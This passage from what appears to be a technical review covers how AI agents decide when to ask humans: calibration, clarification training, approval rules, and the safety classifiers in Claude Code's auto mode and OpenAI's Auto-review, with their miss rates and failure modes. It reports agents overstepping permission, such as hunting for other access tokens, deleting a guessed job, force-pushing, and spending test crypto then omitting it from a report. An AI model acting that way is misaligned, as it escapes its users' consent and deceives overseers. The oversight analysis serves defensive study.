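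Confidence and caution were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy but still escalated most of the time. An agent that rarely asks may be overconfident or may accept a high risk of error, and better calibration would help only if it is overconfident.

Telling a model about the costs can correct its threshold for escalating, but a smaller model may need to reason before it can use that information. The researchers added a sentence stating that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, allowed more reasoning, or did both. The table shows how often two models then chose the option with the lower expected cost.

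| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint only** | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| **Costs stated** | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| **More reasoning** | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| **Both** | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen's decisions improved only when both changes were made. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less, so its decisions were no better. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because even its lowest reasoning setting includes some reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others. All eight models are well behind the best current ones, so the exact thresholds matter less than the finding that thresholds vary widely between models and that nobody chose them.

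### Asking in everyday use

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and users most often interrupted to supply context or corrections. But an interruption does not always mean that the agent should have asked. Users also interrupted because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

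Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. User interruptions also increased with task complexity, but more slowly, and users interrupted less often than the agent asked. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

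An agent with no judgement could produce the same pattern. Suppose it asks at random, with a 2% chance at each step. It then has an 18% chance of asking at least once in a simple 10-step task and a 45% chance, more than twice as high, in a complex 30-step task.

Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were twice as likely to let the agent run without approving each action. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users having switched from checking every step in advance to watching for problems. Their higher interruption rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agent performed worse for them.

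HiL-Bench shows that two agents, or one agent in two settings, can ask about equally often with very different results. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per SQL task and 4.7 per software task, but 54% of its SQL questions addressed a gap, compared with 26% of its software questions. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to clarify instructions, similarly found that some methods asked about equally often when instructions were vague but differed considerably in how well they judged whether an instruction needed clarifying.

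Researchers can judge whether a question was worth asking only if they know what the answer would change. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or scheduling drivers, in which a person holds facts that the agent lacks. An optimisation program works out which of these facts change the best plan. Four leading models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of similar facts that did not, so they favoured useful questions only slightly.

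### Rewarding good questions

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train language models mainly to answer, and give them little guidance on when an answer needs more information. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same.

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. Ask-F1 gives only one score at the end of a task, so they split it into smaller rewards:

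- +0.3 for each question that targets a gap
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered
- at the end, the share of gaps that the agent found, from 0 to 1

Trinh and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all rose. Each copy also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't been trained on, though these gains were smaller. They see this as evidence of a general skill in recognising uncertainty that the agent can't resolve alone. But both kinds of task share the same tool, the same judging model and the same number of gaps, so the model may also have learned to expect gaps and to phrase questions in a way the judge accepts.

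The reward penalises unnecessary questions less than Ask-F1 does. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent finds all four but also asks ten irrelevant questions, which earns 4 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.2. Another asks only two questions, both relevant, and earns 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1. The first agent gets the higher reward, but the second has the higher Ask-F1, 67% to 44%. In such a task, finding a new gap adds 0.55 in total, so a speculative question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. Precision rose in the experiment, so the model did not exploit this, but longer training might lead it to.

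All the training tasks also contained gaps, so the model never saw a complete request that needed no questions. Other methods include such requests. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their training has one reward for deciding correctly whether to ask and another for the quality of the question. To measure quality, a fixed reference model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. A question is valuable if the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, for example, and gets no reward if the reply doesn't change it. The trained model, with 7 billion parameters, beat the strongest earlier method on three sets of ambiguous questions, but these tested question answering rather than long tasks.

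Training with simulated users can also teach an agent to expect too much from people. HiL-Bench's tool always has the exact answer and keeps answering however many questions the agent asks. In Zhou's experiment, which involved 19 people in 79 sessions, 43% of people's replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An agent trained on such a simulator may not learn to check an answer or ask a follow-up question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, without telling the agent the limit. It then tests the agent with real users, who write their own requests and decide when to stop answering.

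### Teaching the cost calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught Qwen3.5-9B when to escalate by fine-tuning it on worked examples. In each example, the answer calculates the error rate from the accuracy given in the hint, multiplies it by the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of an escalation, and compares the result with 1, the cost of escalating. If the accuracy is 80% and an error costs 10 times as much as an escalation, acting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the model should escalate. If an error costs only 4 times as much, the expected cost is 0.8, so it should act.

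With the original wording of the costs, the trained model chose correctly in 100% of cases at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. It did the same with almost every other wording. However, the hint supplied the accuracy, so the model only had to read a number and do a short calculation.

When the researchers removed the hint, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on the two tasks they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75 and 85%. At extreme cost ratios this hardly matters, because any figure in that range leads to the same decision, which is usually right. At a ratio of 4, however, the cutoff is 75%, so the model almost always acted, regardless of the case's difficulty, and was right only 48 to 68% of the time. An agent that has learned this calculation can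 therefore give a convincing explanation for a decision based on an invented number.

A good estimate of the chance of success is still missing, and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains a model to provide one. At each step, the agent states its confidence c that the whole task will succeed. When the task ends, each step earns 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward encourages honest estimates. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that says 30% earns 0.79 on average, while one that says 90% earns 0.43.

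Hathidara applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model doing household tasks in a text-based simulator. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did not get worse at the tasks. In separate training on recorded runs, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence had about 4.3 times the average success rate.

Part of that result reflects how far a run had got. In two of the three environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained model's confidence. After Hathidara removed this influence, the trained model's confidence still predicted success somewhat, while the untrained model's confidence was close to chance.

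The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence could help a person choose which tasks to keep for themselves, but it is a weaker guide to when the agent should stop partway through a task.

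## Approval rules and separate classifiers

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval won't ask if it has no doubts. Anthropic describes overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the user's goal but takes a step towards it that the user would not have approved. In one incident, an agent hit an authentication error and searched the machine's settings for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the cluster job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

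Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) note in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI trains Codex to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. An agent that skips the step may not report it either. An OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report (Ofonagoro, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, 2026). Developers therefore often leave the decision about when to ask a human to fixed rules or a second model.

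### Fixed rules

A fixed rule states whether the agent may take a given kind of action, must ask first or may never take it. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that applies to OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots. Before every purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID. The rule applies regardless of the agent's confidence, and each approval covers only that purchase, so it is clear later what the user agreed to.

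However, the rule applies regardless of context, so a repeat order of printer paper needs the same check as a non-refundable hotel booking. OpenAI expects that users will eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and let the agent make purchases within them. But a $50 limit would still allow a $40 purchase whether or not the user wants the item.

Context matters even more for coding agents because the same command can be harmless or disastrous. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one can leak secrets. By default, Codex works in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access, and it asks the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 crossed the sandbox boundary and would have interrupted the user,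 often for mundane actions such as network requests.

Users often respond to frequent approval requests by loosening the rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules were similarly broad. A rule that requires approval too often may therefore protect less than one that requires it less often.

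Fixed rules work well when the user wants the same answer every time. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block commands that delete a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set up Claude Code to never automatically approve messages to other people.

### How auto mode checks an action

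Claude Code's auto mode uses fixed rules for the easy cases and a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action, for the rest. It sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and user rules:** Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
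2. **Edits inside the project folder:** These also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. **Everything else:** The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project. It also checks the creation of subagents, additional agents that take on part of the work.

The classifier begins with a fast filter that answers yes or no in one token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons before it decides. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the computation.

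The classifier's instructions include more than 20 default rules for what to block, such as irreversible deletion, weakened security settings and changes that skip review on shared systems. The classifier checks these rules, then a short list of exceptions, then whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise.

Anthropic also tested what information to give the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent more room to frame its choices. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic therefore chose to include the user's messages and the tool calls. Without the tool results,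 though, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that name in a search or invented it.

By August 2026, Anthropic had filled some of these gaps by supplying facts directly. The classifier now checks whether code is going to a public or private repository. It also receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved code changes.

### Error rates

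Anthropic tested the fast filter alone and the full system on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Filter, then reasoning** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning can only release actions that the filter flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch actions the filter missed. Here it released about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught.

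Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the filter alone would catch about nine of the ten dangerous ones and block about 850 harmless ones. With reasoning, the system would catch about eight dangerous actions and block 40 harmless ones. Precision, the share of blocked actions that are dangerous, would rise from about 1% to 17%, so most of the actions the full system blocked would still be harmless.

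The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and in a later trial with 1,053 paid testers it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

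Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. But users choose which mode to use. One engineer at the technology company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions may contain more serious harm because the work is riskier.

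### Inferring consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's stored history, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

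Consent is hard to infer because people usually name a goal and leave out the steps. Someone who asks an agent to publish a web page has agreed to let it upload files, even without saying so, but not to let it overwrite the site's other pages. The user's messages help the classifier allow risky actions the user wants, but they can also lead it to allow actions the user hasn't agreed to. This would explain why removing the messages reduced misses and caused more unnecessary blocks.

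Delegation makes consent harder to trace. A subagent gets its instructions from another agent, but they appear in its record as if a user had written them, so the whole task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

Designers can avoid some of these judgements by prohibiting certain actions even when the user consents. Anthropic has added "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier should never approve these actions, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

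Another option is to ask the user to approve a specific action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a Codex user can approve one retry of an action that the reviewer has denied. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial. OpenAI also lets users approve a type of action for a whole session. This reduces the number of approval requests, but the user may not foresee every action the approval will cover.

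### Blocking without asking

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually keeps control. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. If no safer approach works, the agent can ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In an unattended run with no way to reach a person, the program stops instead.

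Letting the agent try again makes false alarms much less disruptive. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. If every false alarm stopped the work until a person answered, an overnight job could lose hours. With auto mode, the agent usually finds another way after a single retry, which uses some computation but doesn't require the user's attention.

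If the user wanted the blocked action, the retry may still give them a worse result. False alarms can also accumulate in very long sessions. At the same rate, 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 false alarms, enough to bring back manual approval.

Figures from two companies suggest that blocks are fairly common but often don't reach the user. Gusto found at least one auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. The coding tool Cursor uses a similar classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but only about 7% of chats in that mode lead to any interruption.

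### Auto-review and confirmations at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, uses a second agent to review requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the number of interruptions fell from 720 to three.

Auto-review's second agent receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the main agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could check where a job name came from, but the main agent's explanations could influence it. Anthropic's tests favoured leaving this material out, though the result may not apply to OpenAI's model and instructions.

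Auto-review also checks fewer kinds of action than auto mode. If an agent used a shell command to delete a file inside the project folder, like the credentials file in Qu and colleagues' tests, auto mode would normally send the command to its classifier. Codex would normally run it without review because the sandbox already permits changes there.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for auto mode. This doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because OpenAI tested it on synthetic cases and Anthropic tested auto mode on real ones. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. The remaining 0.9% is a share of only the actions that needed approval, so it isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate.

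The systems also limit repeated blocks differently. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Older reviews drop out of the count, so occasional false alarms don't add up over a long run as they do in auto mode.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. OpenAI's Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI's guidance as of September 2026 recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of the desktop app have to enable Auto-review in the settings.

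For agents that operate apps and websites, OpenAI still relies on confirmations. Codex asks the user before using an app on their computer, even if Auto-review is on. ChatGPT Work, which can complete tasks on some websites where the user is signed in, asks before "consequential actions, such as completing a reservation or payment". Foma (2026), an AI agent with a blog, quotes this wording from OpenAI's release notes of 25 August 2026. A payment is easy to recognise, but deciding what else is consequential requires judgement about context. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists both rules that users can set and a separate check before the agent acts.

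## Setting the threshold from costs

Fixed approval rules apply regardless of the cost of a mistake. A designer who can estimate that cost and the cost of asking a human can instead calculate how sure the agent should be before it acts alone.

### The basic rule

Let c be the cost of interrupting a person, w the cost of an uncaught error, and p the agent's chance of being right. Asking costs c, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w. Asking is therefore cheaper when

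p < 1 − c/w

Suppose a question takes 2 minutes of someone's time and an error takes 40 minutes to repair. Then c/w is 2/40, so the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%. At a 3% chance, the expected repair time from acting without asking is 1.2 minutes, less than the question takes. At 10%, it is 4 minutes, twice as long as the question takes.

The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a program may refuse to classify an unclear case. C. K. Chow described the best way to do this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The program needs to know only whether its chance of being right is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a refusal costs a fifth as much as an error. The program should then classify any case it is more than 80% sure of, whether the true figure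 is 88% or 96%. For language agents, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the agent's confidence is accurate. By this formula, the implicit threshold of 53% that they measured for GPT-5-mini would suit errors about twice as costly as a question, and GPT-5-nano's 91% would suit errors 11 times as costly.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the program refuses at different thresholds. Suppose an agent hands back 20% of its actions when the limit on its chance of error is 5%, and 12% when the limit is 10%. Each of the 8% of actions in between has a 5 to 10% chance of going wrong, so raising the limit from 5% to 10% adds errors on 0.4 to 0.8% of all actions. A designer can work this out without knowing which actions were right, but only if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

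DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show that if an agent's stated confidence is always μ above its true chance p of being right, it asks only when p < 1 − c/w − μ. In the example, an agent that overestimates itself by 3 points acts whenever its true chance is at least 92%. At 92%, acting loses an expected 3.2 minutes, while asking takes two. A designer who knew about this bias could cancel it by raising the threshold on stated confidence from 95% to 98%.

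Real biases vary from case to case, as GPT-5-mini's did between loans and comments, so a single correction may not work. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A designer could likewise set separate thresholds for file edits and messages, but would need enough data on each. Five errors in 100 past actions are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 11%, so that sample is too small to tell whether the rate is above 5%.

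### When the person can be wrong

The basic rule assumes that asking always prevents the error, but a person may approve a bad action. The extension below is a new derivation, not a result from Chow or from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, though it uses the same comparison. Let e be the agent's chance of error and h the catch rate, the share of errors that the person stops when asked. Acting still costs e × w. Asking costs c + (1 − h) × e × w, because the person misses the remaining errors. The agent should therefore ask when

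e > c/(h × w)

With the same two-minute question and 40-minute error, the threshold doubles to 10% if the person catches half of the errors. It rises to about 37% if they catch only 13.6% (h = 0.136). If they catch less than 5%, asking never saves time on average.

The formula assumes that the person never spoils a good action and catches all kinds of error equally well. If someone notices nearly every wrong recipient but few subtle bugs, the agent should ask about recipients at a lower chance of error than about code. The catch rate may also fall if the agent asks too often, so a designer can't always treat h as fixed while adjusting the threshold.

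Research on learning to defer covers the more general problem in which the expert who decides instead of the program can also be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if only errors matter, the program should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right about that case. They note that a cost for consulting the expert is easy to add. The program should then defer only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the program's by more than c/w.

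Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of being right and the expert 84%. Asking would raise the chance of being right by only 4 points, which saves 1.6 minutes on average, less than the two minutes the question takes. The agent therefore shouldn't ask, even though its 20% chance of error is far above the basic rule's 5% threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule is the special case of this comparison in which the second decision-maker is perfect. The catch-rate formula is another special case, in which the person raises the chance of being right by h × e. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the comparison to a group, where the system follows whoever is most likely to be right.

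Mozannar and Sontag's method learns this comparison from past cases that the expert also decided. The model outputs a score for each possible answer and one for deferring. On each example, training raises the score of the right answer and, if the expert got that example right, the score for deferring. In use, the model picks the option with the highest score, whether that is an answer or deferring.

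Training both parts together also lets the program specialise. In one of their examples, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the program can separate the classes only with a straight line. If the program is trained alone, it tries to fit both groups and probably fits neither. If training takes the expert into account, the program can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

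An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, made the comparison depend on time and on the expert's recent results. They simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people labelling images. Their system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. The gains were similar when they replayed the people's actual answers, though the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning each person's usual pattern, since removing all feedback on recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Such a system gets results from the expert only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no results that would show they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally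 to check. Their experiments counted only errors and assigned no cost to the expert's time.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

With a poor reviewer, acting and asking can both be bad options. If an action has a 30% chance of causing the 40-minute error and the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, acting loses an expected 12 minutes and asking loses 12.4. It may be better not to take the action at all.

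*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) included this third choice in the calculation. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. It then created the appointment, asked the user, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value.

The table gives invented values, in minutes saved or lost, for an agent that is unsure whether the user wants an action. A wanted action saves 10 minutes, an unwanted one wastes 40, and asking the user takes two, whatever the answer.

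| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | +10 | −40 |
| **Ask** | +8 | −2 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 |

If p is now the probability that the user wants the action, asking is worth 10p − 2 minutes on average, so it beats doing nothing when p exceeds 20%. Acting beats asking when p exceeds 95%, as in the basic rule. The agent should therefore do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 95%, and act above 95%.

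Both thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to act, which lowers it. When interrupting the user does more harm, the range in which the agent should ask narrows from both ends. If the question in the example took five minutes of the user's time, the agent should ask only between 50% and 87.5%. At eight minutes the range disappears, and the agent should act above 80% and otherwise do nothing.

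LookOut let users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. If a user ignored its question, it withdrew without acting. A block in Claude Code's auto mode has a similar effect. But inaction may also cause damage, as when a robot stops in a doorway or an agent abandons a half-finished database update, and the comparison should include that damage.

### Costs that differ between actions

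The harm an error does depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. If reversing an edit takes five minutes, a two-minute question is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds 40%. If rebuilding a deleted branch would take 2,000 minutes, the agent should ask when the chance exceeds 0.1%.

Delay adds to the cost of asking. If waiting an hour for an answer loses the agent the equivalent of six minutes of work, c rises from two minutes to eight, and the threshold for a 40-minute error rises from 5% to 20%. Delay can also make the answer less useful, which is equivalent to lowering the catch rate. For example, if a robot is losing its grip on an object, help that arrives after the object has dropped is too late.

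*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of refusing that varies from case to case. The cost of an error can vary too, and using its average can then give the wrong decision for almost every action. Suppose asking takes 2 minutes, and an error would lose 10 minutes on each of 99 actions and 3,010 minutes on one other. The average loss is 40 minutes, which gives a threshold of 5% for every action. The right thresholds are 20% for the 99 ordinary actions and less than 0.07% for the dangerous one. If every action had a 3% chance of error, an agent that used the average would never ask, although the dangerous action had an expected cost of 90 minutes. If every action had a 10% chance, the agent would ask about all 100, and 99 of the questions would take more time than they saved.

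For very large losses, the formula requires more precision than any confidence estimate can provide. If an error would lose a million minutes, the agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds one in 500,000. Checking whether an agent can recognise so small a chance would take a huge number of past cases, so a fixed rule that always requires approval is more practical.

Even asking a person may not reduce the expected loss enough. If the chance of the million-minute error is 0.1% and the person catches half of the errors, the expected loss is still 500 minutes. The designer may do better to forbid the action or make it reversible. A backup that cuts the time lost to a mistaken deletion from 2,000 minutes to 10 raises the threshold for asking from 0.1% to 20%, so the agent can also ask much less often.

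### Asking now or later

An agent can also carry on for a while and ask later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is on the wrong track, and one more step, which takes 0.1 minutes, would show whether it is. If it takes that step first, it needs to ask only if it is on the wrong track, so the expected time lost is 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3 minutes. Asking immediately would take two minutes, and finishing without asking would lose an expected four.

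But the extra step may itself cause the 40-minute error before anyone can intervene. Let r be the chance that it does, given that the agent is on the wrong track. Waiting then loses an average of 0.3 + 3.8r minutes, which is less than two only if r is below about 45%. For a 400-minute error, r would have to be below about 4%.

Deciding when to hand over is an optimal stopping problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies it for a small language model that can hand its task to a stronger model rather than a person, and the analysis leaves out human attention and fatigue. As the small model writes, the system updates b, its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be right. The analysis assigns a penalty of κ to each further step, γ to handing over, and L to a wrong answer. The stronger model is right with probability q.

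A short-sighted rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. With T − t steps left, it hands over when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

At the last step, and with a perfect helper, this becomes b < 1 − γ/L, the basic rule. At earlier steps, it ignores the possibility of handing over later, with more evidence. The optimal policy accounts for this by working backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, it compares the cost of handing over with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of choosing optimally afterwards. Shaikh proves that this still gives a single threshold for each step. The proof assumes that signals at different steps are independent given the task's eventual outcome, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real text.

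In a simulation with 40 steps, the small model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The short-sighted threshold started at 0.83, so the system handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. The optimal threshold started at about 0.02, rose slowly to 0.08, and jumped to 0.75 at the last step.

| | Tasks handed over | Right answers | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted rule** | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
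| **Optimal policy** | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

A constant threshold, chosen by trying many values, did almost as well as the optimal policy, getting 95.8% of answers right at the same cost. The optimal thresholds also depend on the cost of each step. When Shaikh multiplied that cost by ten, the best policy was to hand over immediately.

Waiting does little harm in this model because a bad sentence in a draft hurts nobody and the stronger model can always start again. Starting again may not undo the harm when an agent sends payments or deletes files, so such low early thresholds could be dangerous there.

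All these policies depend on accurate beliefs. Shaikh shows that, at the short-sighted threshold, errors in the system's belief add at most L times their average size to the expected cost. If a wrong answer wastes 40 minutes and the belief is off by 5 percentage points on average, the errors add at most two minutes per decision, as much as the question to the human took in the earlier examples. In another simulation, 30% of the tasks that the small model would fail gave the same signals as successful ones. The system handed over fewer tasks because these failures looked safe, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

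The limit doesn't prove Shaikh's conclusion that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule, because it measures only the harm from inaccurate beliefs. In the first simulation, the beliefs were accurate, but the short-sighted rule's accuracy was still 2.6 points below the optimal policy's.

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 programming tasks with two real models. The small one solved 62% and the larger one 81%, but the larger one solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed (56%). That 56% corresponds to the catch rate, so a designer who used 81% instead would overestimate the value of handing over. When the system handed over as soon as its belief fell below 50%, it solved 75% of tasks with about as many generated tokens as the small model used alone. Waiting for complete drafts before deciding gave the same result but took 41% more tokens than the small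 model alone. However, tokens from the larger model cost more, so the token counts don't show the true saving. The belief was also barely better than chance at the start of an answer. The test used a constant threshold, so it provides no evidence about the optimal policy on real models.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Minimising the average cost makes sense when good results can compensate for bad ones. If one error could end the whole undertaking, the relevant measure is the chance of avoiding that error at every step. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe per action becomes a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over 1,000 independent actions.

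Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and compare the product with the mentor's. Their first theorem shows that if the share of steps at which the agent asks shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid it. The proof divides the situations into many small regions and makes the safe action in each unrelated to the safe action in the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice about most regions and has to guess.

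A better result is possible under two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless, and an action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers, some of which it requests at random. It takes the policy's action if the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the task gets longer, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

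*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also do their task well. It gives the example of a choice between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that learns only by trying won't know which is which until it is too late, but a mentor can tell it beforehand.

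These theorems support using novelty as a trigger when errors are irreversible, but they don't provide a practical threshold. In the 2025 paper, the upper bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a situation. With ten numbers and a million steps, the bound is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from someone who overlooks a danger may overlook it too.

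## False alarms, fatigue and the quality of human answers

How often a person stops a real error depends partly on how many needless questions came before it. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, Anthropic's full auto mode classifier would raise about 48 alarms, eight of them real. Its fast filter alone would raise about 860, nine of them real. If every alarm went to a person, using the filter alone would mean answering about 810 more alarms to see one more dangerous action.

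If b is the share of actions that are dangerous, d the share of those that the check flags, and f the share of harmless actions it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

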